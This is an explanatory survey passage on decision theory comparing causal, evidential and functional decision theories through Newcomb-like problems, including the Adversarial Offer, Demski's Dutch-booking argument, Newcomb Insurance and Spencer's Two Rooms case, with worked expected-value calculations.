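| EDT | Conditions on her act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on her act | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT for decision rules | Intervenes on her rule, counting physical effects | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on her rule, counting logical effects | One box | Cooperate |

They also distinguish theories by whether the agent takes account of what she has observed. Under FDT, as they define it, she does not, so she sometimes accepts a loss that she can foresee.

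CDT for decision rules gives different advice in the two problems because the agent's rule physically affects a predictor who examines it, but does not affect the copy. Both programs come from the same source code, but changing one after it was compiled would not change the other. To reach cooperation, the agent has to imagine the source code compiling differently wherever anyone compiles it.

Newcomb's problem therefore supports FDT in particular only weakly, and the case of the exact copy supports it much more strongly. A causalist will object to both Spohn's account and CDT applied to decision rules that an agent already facing the boxes cannot now cause herself to have had a different rule.

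### Supposing that a computation came out differently

To use FDT, an agent has to know what would follow if her procedure gave an output that it does not give. But a fixed function logically must give the same output for the same input. If the procedure in fact returns "one box", it is as impossible for it to return "both boxes" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they do not agree on how to evaluate one.

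Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, because she does not yet know her output.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians also use such suppositions to derive contradictions, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one. If an agent reasoned this way about her output, anything would follow from the false supposition. She could conclude that if her procedure returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars. FDT requires her to follow the consequences as far as the forecast and stop before she reaches a contradiction, but nobody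 has said where she should stop.

He adds that her credences might no longer obey the laws of probability. She would be certain that her procedure returns "both boxes", but presumably also certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that it doesn't. This would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT can use a mathematical foundation James Joyce built for CDT, because Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

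It is also unclear how much else should change when an agent imagines FDT giving a different output in Newcomb's problem. For example, should she keep its output in an unrelated decision fixed? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares do not use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". This would avoid the logical difficulties, and it seems to work in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to what kind of agent is choosing. This is less clear for a distant copy. If the agent had been of a different kind, the program in the other room might have stayed the same, unless the supposition also covers everything that runs the agent's program. A supposition about the agent alone would lead back to CDT for decision rules, which recommends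 defecting.

### Deciding what depends on what

Few predictors run an exact copy of the agent's procedure, so FDT also needs an account of when two different systems compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Whether it computes the same function as ours seems to depend on how we interpret the minus sign. A defender of FDT can answer that this does not matter, since we can work out either display from the other. But this reply does not cover predictors that only roughly imitate the agent, and Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, which they do not have.

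Their own examples show how much FDT's advice depends on this. In the psychopath button case, they find it most natural to say that being a psychopath consists in how one's procedure responds to various situations. The graph then has an arrow from the output of Paul's procedure to his being a psychopath, and under FDT he should not press. They note that we could instead treat psychopathy as a condition that sometimes takes control of his actions, like the lesion in another case they discuss.

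In that case, someone can shoot a tyrant. A lesion that 20% of people have makes them bold enough to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Hitting the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot and they always hit. Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion cannot change the output of FDT, because that output is a mathematical fact. It can only affect whether the person acts on it. When FDT is in control, the chance of having the lesion stays at 0.2, so shooting is worth:

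0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

FDT therefore recommends shooting. If we treat psychopathy the same way, Paul's initial credence of 0.05 stays fixed and pressing the button is worth 45, so FDT recommends pressing. FDT's recommendation depends on which graph we draw, even though the story is the same.

In the original population, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so people who shoot average about −16.7, while people who do not shoot average 0. Levinstein and Soares reply that people who shoot may do worse on average, but only because of factors outside FDT's control. Causalists say much the same about two-boxers, so if defenders of FDT treat average winnings as decisive in Newcomb's problem, they need to explain why average winnings are not decisive here.

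### An attempt at a working method

Pearl's methods allow people to learn about causes from observation and experiment. For example, a barometer's needle and rain are correlated, but the needle is no further evidence of rain to someone who already knows the air pressure. Patterns like this help show which way the causal arrows run. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal logical arrows.

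Hebbar hopes to find them from the same kind of pattern. The difficulty is that correlations disappear once the agent is certain of the facts involved. He suggests that she could go back to an earlier state of knowledge, before she knew them. Alternatively, she could compare the shortest arguments for two facts and count the facts as dependent if the arguments share steps. His method has three stages:

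1. Guess which logical facts depend on which, then check the guess against the patterns of dependence and revise it until they agree.
2. To evaluate an output, forget any observation downstream of it, cut the arrows leading into it, and suppose that it occurs.
3. Never update on observations, because an agent who does so while also taking credit for her copies' choices counts the same evidence twice.

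Hebbar says that a proper definition would remove the guess. He is also unsure whether to cut the arrows leading into the output. If the agent leaves them in place, the method becomes a variant of EDT. He does not try to settle the smoking lesion, which he calls "extremely confusing", although FDT's defenders have used it, among other cases, to distinguish FDT from EDT.

Some critics of CDT may not need logical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version of EDT whose agent conditions on her decision rule and ignores what she has observed. It recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a copy, and she could learn the probabilities it requires by watching similar agents. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined. If they are right, someone who rejects CDT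 because of the exact-copy case can adopt this version of EDT without first having a theory of impossible computations.

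## Losing money in a single choice

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT typically wins less than a one-boxer, but she doesn't lose money. Nobody profits from staging the problem either, because the predictor supplies the prizes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this matters in practice. Someone could believe that one-boxing is rational and still follow CDT, because she is so unlikely ever to face Newcomb's problem. But if followers of CDT would willingly hand over money in some other game, people would have a reason to seek them out and offer them that game.

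### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a game, which they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes, B₁ and B₂, for $1 each. He may buy one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his expected winnings, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she could not predict. His net gains are:

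| | Seller predicted B₁ | Seller predicted B₂ | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B₁ | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B₂ | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The game has much the same structure as the Frustrater, except that there the agent could not end up poorer than she began.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted B₁, B₂ and neither. They add up to 1. B₁ contains $3 unless she predicted that he would buy it, so for CDT:

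U(B₁) = 3(p₀ + p₂) − 1

U(B₂) = 3(p₀ + p₁) − 1

U(B₁) + U(B₂) = 3(2p₀ + p₁ + p₂) − 2 = 3(1 + p₀) − 2 = 1 + 3p₀

Two numbers below 0.5 cannot add up to 1 or more, so whatever he believes about the prediction, at least one box is worth $0.50 or more to him after he pays for it. Buying neither box is worth $0, so CDT recommends buying one.

But the box he buys contains $3 only if the seller was wrong about him, which happens a quarter of the time. For EDT, either purchase is worth:

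V(buy) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

If 100 people each buy a box, the seller collects $100 and the buyers find about $75 in total. She loses nothing when someone doesn't buy, because she keeps the boxes. EDT recommends buying neither box, as do the other one-boxing theories that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider.

Further deliberation does not stop the buyer from losing money. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, each of the other two predictions is equally likely. If the buyer is sure he will buy B₁, he expects to lose $0.25 by buying it and to gain about $1.63 by buying B₂. If he switches to B₂, these values swap. If he deliberates until he is equally likely to buy either box, he expects to gain about $0.69 from each, so he still buys one. But he loses $0.25 on average if the seller can predict which one he ends up buying.

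### What kind of loss this is

The figure of −$0.25 uses the probability that a box contains money given that the buyer chooses it. Causalists deny that this probability should guide the choice, and a causalist buyer calculates that he is getting a bargain. The loss is also not certain, since a quarter of buyers gain $2. The argument therefore shows that agents who are somewhat predictable, and know it, lose money in expectation as the seller calculates it. The loss would be certain if the seller's predictions were never wrong, and Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a two-stage version that guarantees a loss without perfect prediction.

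The buyer must know that he is predictable. If he wrongly thought the seller was only guessing, EDT would also recommend buying, and his losses would show only that he was misinformed. The seller doesn't need to know any more about the boxes' contents than the buyer does, since someone else can make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed.

The causalist also cannot easily dismiss the seller's figure as one that only an evidentialist would use. Once the buyer has paid for B₁, his purchase is part of his evidence, so he too should think that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents. He could have foreseen this before he paid. As in the Frustrater case, he cannot say that the money was never there for him to take, and here he could have kept his own dollar by buying neither box.

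A causalist can reply that someone who buys nothing also acts strangely. If he knows he will decline, he should be at least 75% confident that both boxes are full. A friend who could see inside would probably tell him to buy either one and make $2. If an accurate seller repeats the offer, someone who always declines can look back and see that buying B₁ every time would have made him money, if the boxes had been filled the same way. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a simplified version of the offer to show that no agent can always satisfy Hannan-consistency, which requires an agent to do about as well in the long run as the best single option would have done in hindsight.

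The intuition that favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem therefore also arises here, and a committed causalist may still be drawn to it. But acting on it in Newcomb's problem gains the agent $1,000, whereas here the agent can expect to lose money to someone who set up the game for that purpose.

### How little accuracy the seller needs

A seller who knows that the buyer will take one of the boxes can predict which one with 50% accuracy by guessing at random. If she can predict any better than that, she can choose a prize that makes her a profit on average. Let her accuracy be ½ + ε and the prize be X dollars. The CDT formula gives at least one box a value of X/2 − 1 or more, so a follower of CDT will buy if X is greater than 2. The seller loses the prize with probability ½ − ε, so she makes a profit on average if X is less than 2/(1 − 2ε).

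| Accuracy | Prizes that work | Example | CDT's value for the better box | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2 to $2.04 | $2.02 | at least $0.01 | about $0.01 |
| 0.55 | $2 to $2.22 | $2.10 | at least $0.05 | about $0.06 |
| 0.75 | $2 to $4 | $3 | at least $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 0.9 | $2 to $10 | $6 | at least $2 | $0.40 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

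The comparison suggests a realistic version. Suppose a stranger offers to play you for money, paying you $12 if you win and taking $10 if she wins. You know from experience that she beats you 40% of the time and you beat her 30% of the time, so you lose an average of 40 cents a round. But whatever she throws, one of your three replies wins $12, one draws and one loses $10. These amounts add up to $2, so when CDT is used to calculate the expected value of each reply, the average is about 67 cents, and at least one reply must be worth that much or more. Under CDT, then, you should play.

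Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, independently came up with a very similar game. A player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor has correctly guessed what the player says, the player loses 1 and the game continues. If the guess is wrong, the player gains 3 and the game ends. At least one of the two words must have a probability of ½ or more of differing from the guess, so for CDT the better word is always worth at least:

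½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1

If the predictor is nearly perfect, a follower of CDT can keep losing indefinitely, while a follower of EDT or FDT would leave after a few rounds. Armstrong says this is because a CDT agent can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting it. That seems too strong, because the agent can remember its losses and expect more of them. It keeps losing because following CDT means ignoring the link between its current choice and the predictor's current guess, however many losses have confirmed that link.

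### Whether anyone can predict a follower of CDT

The most convincing defence would show that nobody could make such an offer successfully. A causalist might say that anyone whose choices the seller can predict is not really following CDT, because a true follower would outthink her or choose unpredictably.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with the example of a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. She can run the code to see what the program will do, however it makes decisions. The causalist would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. The CDT formula requires only that an agent have credences and choose the option with the highest expected utility, and a program can do that.

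Neal gives a more detailed version of the defence for human beings. He discusses a different game, in which CDT's advice also keeps changing as a participant deliberates. He imagines a display that shows her current choice and a button that changes it. A bell rings when ten minutes are left, but she doesn't know exactly when her time will run out. Each time she settles on one option, the other looks better, so she keeps pressing the button. Her final choice depends on exactly when she pressed it, which might depend on a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair.

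Neal concludes that following CDT in such a case amounts to choosing at random, even if the participant never meant to, so forbidding randomising also forbids following CDT. He thinks a predictor could succeed only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, even if 80% accuracy were enough. He suggests that the same might be true of the Adversarial Offer, but does not try to prove it.

There are two reasons to doubt that it is. First, Neal's game requires a predictor that is right more than 75% of the time, but the seller only needs to beat 50%. A buyer who keeps changing his mind might still end up with the left-hand box 55% of the time without noticing. People who play rock-paper-scissors fall into patterns even though they have good reason to be unpredictable. Second, Neal's argument concerns human beings, whereas simulating a program in detail may be as simple as running a second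 copy of it.

A causalist can concede that such offers are possible but say that CDT was never intended for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car under water. They doubt it will satisfy many decision theorists, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. If predictors are outside CDT's scope, causalists can no longer claim to be right about Newcomb's problem, and predictable agents still need another theory for deciding what to do.

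### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer has a coin and the seller cannot predict how it will land. She has filled at least one box, so if he tosses the coin to choose between them, he has at least an even chance of getting $3. He then gains at least $0.50 on average, so her scheme fails.

However, CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing the coin, because the value of the toss is the average of the two boxes' values, which cannot be higher than the value of the better box. He is willing to toss it only if he values the boxes equally. Even then, CDT also allows him to break the tie alphabetically, and the seller can exploit a buyer who does so. She might also be able to prevent a tie by adding a cent to B₁.

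The seller could protect herself against buyers who toss a coin when indifferent by putting nothing in either box if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. But this may lose her sales, because the buyer might suspect that she expected a coin toss and left both boxes empty, in which case CDT may recommend buying neither.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch the buyer and, if she sees him toss a coin, remove the money from both boxes before he opens one. CDT takes this into account, because tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty. If she always notices, choosing a box by coin toss is worth −$1. Even if she notices only occasionally, the toss is worse than buying the box that looks better. A follower of CDT will not toss the coin, so the original derivation applies again and he buys a box. A causalist may object that people can randomise in their heads.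 Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that detecting the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" is no less realistic than predicting a choice.

They also describe a scheme in which she does not have to watch him. She leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise, but raises the prize to make up for his suspicions. If he is 80% confident that both boxes are empty, he must think at least one box has a 10% chance or more of containing the prize, so he will buy if the prize is $12. This scheme demands much more of the seller than the original offer did, because she has to know how suspicious he is and, to make a profit, be right about buyers more than 11 times out of 12.

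### Looking for a ratifiable option

Some causalists think an agent should choose only ratifiable options. The original offer has none. If the buyer supposes he will buy B₁, B₂ looks better, and vice versa. If he supposes he will buy neither, both boxes are probably full, so buying either one looks better than declining.

If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, however, buying each box with probability ½ is ratifiable, because neither box looks better than the other and both look better than declining. The requirement to choose a ratifiable option therefore gives the buyer a positive reason to randomise, which the CDT formula did not.

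The seller can take this away by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. If he supposes that he will toss the coin, he should expect both boxes to be empty and prefer to keep his dollar. No other option is ratifiable either, for the same reasons as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that ratifiability does not help him. He could insist that he can hide that he is randomising, but they think he might as well then say that predictors are impossible or irrelevant.

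Whether the seller can do this depends on how she makes her predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that choose each option with some probability and whose payoffs depend on those probabilities. They prove that a ratifiable set of probabilities always exists if the payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities never make the payoffs jump. They expect this condition to hold in many realistic cases, because even a predictor with an agent's source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the code several times.

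This matters for the Adversarial Offer because a ratifiable policy cannot lose money on average when the buyer is free to decline. Every option he might take has to look at least as good as keeping his dollar, even after he takes account of how he chooses. Suppose that the seller runs the buyer's program twice and fills the boxes as usual if the two results match, but leaves both empty if they differ. If he buys each box with probability x, the chance that B₁ contains $3 is:

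x² + (1 − 2x)²

The first term is the chance that both runs end in buying B₂, and the second is the chance that both end in buying neither. Buying a box breaks even when the two terms add up to one third, which happens when x is about 0.237. So he can buy each box about 24% of the time and decline about 53% of the time, and no option will look better than another. On average, neither he nor the seller gains anything.

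To defeat the buyer, she has to react to any randomising, however slight, perhaps by searching his code for any use of random numbers. A causalist could call this unfair, because she punishes the way he chooses rather than the choice itself. But the buyer knows the rules and can protect himself by keeping his dollar, so a good theory should be able to recommend that. A theory that falls back on EDT's formula when no option is ratifiable does recommend it, though that rule gave poor advice in Skyrms's case of the three shells.

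### Imprecise credences

The derivation assumes that the buyer has exact credences about the seller's prediction, but he may not. He knows how likely each box is to be empty if he buys it, but he may have no good evidence about which prediction she made. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causalist could represent this uncertainty with several sets of credences and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst.

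Suppose that one set of credences gives a probability of 0.75 to the seller having predicted B₁, and another gives the same probability to her having predicted B₂. B₁ is worth −$0.25 on the first, and B₂ is worth −$0.25 on the second. Declining is worth $0 on both, so the buyer declines. The same rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent considers credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that the million is there, the worst value is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. A causalist who adopts the rule can therefore refuse the seller's offer without giving up causal dominance.

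*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working program that plans by worst-case expectations in simple Newcomb-like problems.

This reply depends on the pessimistic decision rule. Another rule for imprecise credences permits any option that comes out best on at least one of the exact sets of credences. This rule never permits the buyer to decline, because on every exact set one of the boxes is worth at least $0.50. The causalist therefore has to defend the pessimistic rule as well as imprecise credences.

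The reply also works only if the buyer does not use his knowledge of what he will do. If he knows that he will decline because he judges options by their worst case, he should assign a probability of 0.75 to the seller having predicted this and filled both boxes. Buying either box then has an expected gain of at least 3 × 0.75 − 1 = $1.25 on every set of credences he still considers reasonable, so under the pessimistic rule he should buy. A causalist can avoid this by agreeing with Price that an agent cannot predict an act while deliberating about it.

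Even then, the buyer might have precise evidence about the boxes from other people's purchases. Suppose he learns that 500 of the last 1,000 buyers took B₁ and 500 took B₂, and that each box contained $3 in half of those sales. If he has no reason to think his own case is different, his credence that each box is full should be about ½. He then has little reason to keep his credences imprecise, and CDT values buying either box at $0.50 after subtracting the $1 price. But if the seller predicted three-quarters of those buyers correctly, 750 of them paid a dollar for an empty box.

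## Losing money over a sequence of choices

A buyer who follows CDT in the Adversarial Offer loses money only on average, and causalists think this average should not guide his choice. If he has to choose twice, a seller can make the loss certain without predicting perfectly. Other critics describe sequences in which a follower of CDT turns down guaranteed money or pays for something she could have had for free. Causalists usually reply that nobody can make later choices in advance, so each choice can be rational even if together they lose money. This reply works much better for some of the sequences than for others.

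### Paying to avoid a bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their game by two days. On Sunday the seller predicts which box the buyer will purchase and fills the boxes as before. She will offer them for sale on Tuesday unless he pays her $0.20 on Monday. The buyer knows all this, but he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

The buyer follows CDT, so he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. On Monday that purchase is still in the future, and he treats it like any other event he is unsure about. The box he ends up with has a 25% chance of containing $3:

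Refuse Monday's offer: 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

Pay to opt out: −0.20

So he pays, and he loses 20 cents for certain, even though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. This makes the scheme a diachronic Dutch book, although the seller is wrong a quarter of the time.

Paying on Monday is not the mistake, since someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The seller would prefer him to refuse to pay, because she makes 25 cents on average when he buys a box. Unlike in the one-stage game, a causalist can't dismiss the value of −$0.25 as one that only an evidentialist would use, because the buyer himself, following CDT, assigns that value on Monday to Tuesday's purchase.

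Causalists can answer that an agent's view of a choice may reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would commit to one-boxing before the forecast but takes both boxes after it. Few decision theorists object, because she can no longer influence the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem but point out that the buyer's situation does not change in this way between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new before Tuesday. The only difference is that the purchase is now a present act instead of a future one.

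This seems right, but the scheme requires all the same conditions as the one-stage game. The seller must predict better than chance, and the buyer must be unable to defeat her by randomising. A causalist who finds a reason not to buy on Tuesday, such as the pessimistic rule for imprecise credences, also has no reason to pay on Monday.

### A ticket sold and bought back

Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that a simpler scheme, selling the buyer a box and then charging him a small fee to return it, fails if he foresees that he will pay the fee, because he then won't buy the box. The same difficulty affects a more general scheme by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, who sketched it in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a revised argument in October 2020. Demski argues that a bookie can profit from any agent whose causal expectation for an act differs from her expectation conditional on the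 act, provided she gives the act some probability.

We can apply the scheme to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 that she will take one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, so one-boxing is worth $108,000 by the CDT formula and $990,000 by the EDT formula. The bookie offers her a ticket that is void if she takes both boxes. If she takes one box, she receives $892 if it is full and owes $108 if it is empty, which in each case is a thousandth of the difference between her winnings and $108,000.

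Before she decides, her credence is 0.099 that she will take one box and find it full, and 0.001 that she will take one box and find it empty. The ticket is worth:

0.099 × 892 − 0.001 × 108 = 88.20

She gladly buys it for $20. While she is deciding, the bookie offers to buy it back for $10. If she takes both boxes, the ticket is void. If she takes one, the CDT formula still uses her credence of 0.108 that the box is full, which makes the ticket worth:

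0.108 × 892 − 0.892 × 108 = 0

Whichever option she considers, she would rather have the $10, so she sells the ticket and has lost $10 for nothing. The bookie knows no more than she does and does not need to predict her choice.

Demski concludes that a good account of what would happen if an agent performed an act should agree with her conditional expectations, at least for acts she might perform. He does not conclude that EDT is correct.

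A causalist can reply that an agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem knows that she will take both boxes, so the ticket is worthless to her from the start. Even if her credence that she will take one box is 0.001, the ticket is worth only about $0.98. Demski replies that real agents are rarely certain of what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to people who do not always follow it. But it matters why she is uncertain. If she takes one box only when her hand slips, and a slip leaves her no chance to sell the ticket, she keeps it exactly when it is valuable, so her loss is no longer guaranteed.

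A more serious problem is that Demski's scheme works only if the agent fails to plan ahead or does not expect the second offer. Gustafsson's requirement that the victim know the whole set-up rules out both possibilities. If the agent knows about both offers, she can work out that she will sell the ticket for $10 whatever she does. Buying it for $20 would therefore cost her $10, so she refuses. Her valuation of the ticket changes without any new information, as the buyer's valuation of Tuesday's purchase does, but only the buyer loses money despite foreseeing the whole scheme.

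### Newcomb Insurance

Causalists object to one-boxing because, whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer could have done better. Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance is a pair of choices in which the same objection applies to a follower of CDT.

In the first stage, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. In the second, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

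| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

With R for the predictor's accuracy, a bet that the forecast was right is worth 25R − 75(1 − R) = 100R − 75. If R is more than 0.75, CDT and EDT both recommend this bet, whichever boxes she has taken. She knows this in the first stage. With p for her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the CDT values are:

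U(one box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

She therefore takes one box if p is above one half and both if it is below. Whichever she does, if she then bets that the forecast was right, the other choice of boxes and a bet that it was wrong would have paid $50 more in either column.

An evidentialist also makes a dominated pair of choices, since she takes one box and bets that the forecast was right. Ahmed does not deny this, but he wants to show that if "you could have done better" is no objection to CDT here, it is no objection to EDT in Newcomb's problem either.

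In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that causal dominance is attractive because an agent should make the most of the situation she is in. She controls only her present act, so she should treat her later bet like somebody else's act. Similarly, two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought this about alone.

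Spencer gives a similar defence of a version with a certain loss. The transparent box contains $10, and the opaque box contains $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and a bill for $50 otherwise. The bets are the same. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong would earn $25 for certain. Taking both and betting that it was right loses $15 for certain. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent initially thinks each forecast equally likely. Spencer treats her earlier and later selves as two players, and lists the value that each assigns to each pair of choices:

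| | Later self bets that the forecast was right | Later self bets that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | earlier −25, later 55 | earlier 25, later 25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | earlier −15, later −15 | earlier 35, later −45 |

The two selves want the same money but disagree about the forecast, because the later self knows which boxes she took. The earlier self does better by taking both boxes whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting that the forecast was right whatever the earlier self does. So they lose $15, although both would prefer the certain $25. Spencer thinks neither choice is irrational, and he concludes that a perfectly rational person can lose money over a sequence of choices.

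The loss also depends on where her deliberation starts. If she becomes confident that she will take one box, the value of doing so rises to $55 and she has no reason to switch. If she becomes confident that she will take both, the value of taking one falls to −$105 and she again has no reason to switch. When several options are ratifiable, as here, Schwarz favours a version of CDT that chooses the best of them. She then takes one box and can expect $55, the same as an evidentialist.

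Schwarz still finds it puzzling that CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes the two choices separately or together, when she learns nothing relevant in between. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* returns to Ahmed's payoffs and adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees everything except how the coin lands. An agent who could choose both acts at once would toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong, which earns $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, she can take one box, bet that the forecast was right, and collect $125. She earns less when she can choose both acts at once because the predictor is then less likely to have put money in the box. This effect is unusual, but it explains why we shouldn't expect separate choices to match the best plan.

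### Whether anyone could run Newcomb Insurance

Neal argues that nobody could run Newcomb Insurance without simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He had this game in mind when he described the participant who keeps pressing a button to change her choice. She has decided to follow whichever whole strategy looks best and trusts her later self to carry it out. Her undominated strategies are then to take one box or to take both, in either case betting that the forecast was wrong. Taking one box is worth 75 and taking both is worth 200p − 25, so she is indifferent when p is one half. But p rises as she leans towards one box and falls as she leans towards both, so whichever option she leans towards looks worse than the other.

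She therefore keeps changing her mind, with p close to one half. If the predictor cannot tell where she will stop, her final choice is independent of its forecast. With q for the probability that she ends up taking one box, the forecast is right with probability:

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

But the game requires an accuracy above 0.75. Adding money to the transparent box does not help. Neal calculates that the box would have to contain more than $50, but then taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was right would no longer be dominated.

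If the predictor does simulate her, she may be the simulation, so her choice may cause the forecast. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, cares about the real person's winnings, and expects her other self to take one box and bet that the forecast was right. The four strategies in the payoff table are then worth, in order, $125, $100, −$25 and $50 on average. She has no reason to change her mind, and Neal concludes that CDT can recommend the same sensible choice as EDT.

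Neal's argument applies to participants who choose whole strategies. Someone who works backwards from the bet does not keep changing her mind, because leaning towards either option in the first stage makes that option look better. Neal expects many participants to choose whole strategies and says we can't ignore them. But an experimenter could recruit people who work backwards, or use a computer program that does. Schwarz's reply is the better defence of CDT because it works even if somebody can run the game.

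### Two Rooms

Spencer argues against CDT from a principle about rational preference, because he does not think that losing money over a sequence of choices proves CDT false. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would pay it, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. The reasoning is that extra options should never make a decision less attractive to someone who is sure to choose well among them.

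In Two Rooms, the agent gets $35 if she enters Room 1. If she enters Room 2, she faces the Frustrater, who offers her an envelope containing $40 and two boxes containing $100 in total, with little or nothing in the box she is likely to take. She can guarantee herself $40 in Room 2 by taking the envelope, so by the principle she should enter it.

A follower of CDT knows that she would take a box instead. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that box A contains the whole $100, 0.4 that box B does, and 0.2 that they contain $50 each. Suppose also that if one box has all the money, she has a 20% chance of picking it. She should then value Room 2 at:

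0.8 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

So she enters Room 1. If the Frustrater is almost never wrong, Room 2 is worth close to nothing to her.

Spencer thinks a follower of CDT is right to enter Room 1, given what she would do in Room 2. An agent with a lesion that made her choose badly would also have good reason to avoid certain decisions. But a perfectly rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own choices. A follower of CDT does need to, so Spencer concludes that CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

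Treating the agent's successive selves as separate players doesn't help here. Suppose she thinks box A and box B are equally likely to contain the $100. Both selves then value entering Room 2 and taking either box at $50, entering Room 2 and taking the envelope at $40, and entering Room 1 at $35. They agree that every option in Room 2 is better than Room 1, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet she chooses Room 1.

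The same is true of the box seller's Monday offer. If the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either purchase, his Monday and Tuesday selves both value buying a particular box at $0.50, buying nothing at $0, and opting out at −$0.20. He opts out even though both selves rank that option last. The losses in these two schemes are therefore harder to excuse than the loss in Newcomb Insurance, where the selves disagree about which pairs of choices are best.

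A causalist could reject the Guaranteed Principle. Spencer notes that one-boxers might object to the principle because it resembles causal dominance, but causalists cannot object on those grounds. A causalist could instead say that needing protection from one's later choices is no fault if each choice is rational when it is made. But this defence assumes that taking a box from the Frustrater is rational, which Spencer's argument is meant to disprove.

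Solomon's risk-averse version of CDT sometimes allows an agent to take the envelope, but she should still prefer the $35 to entering Room 2. With a 90% accurate Frustrater, she would still have about a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing, and her aversion to risk lowers the value of entering to about $30.

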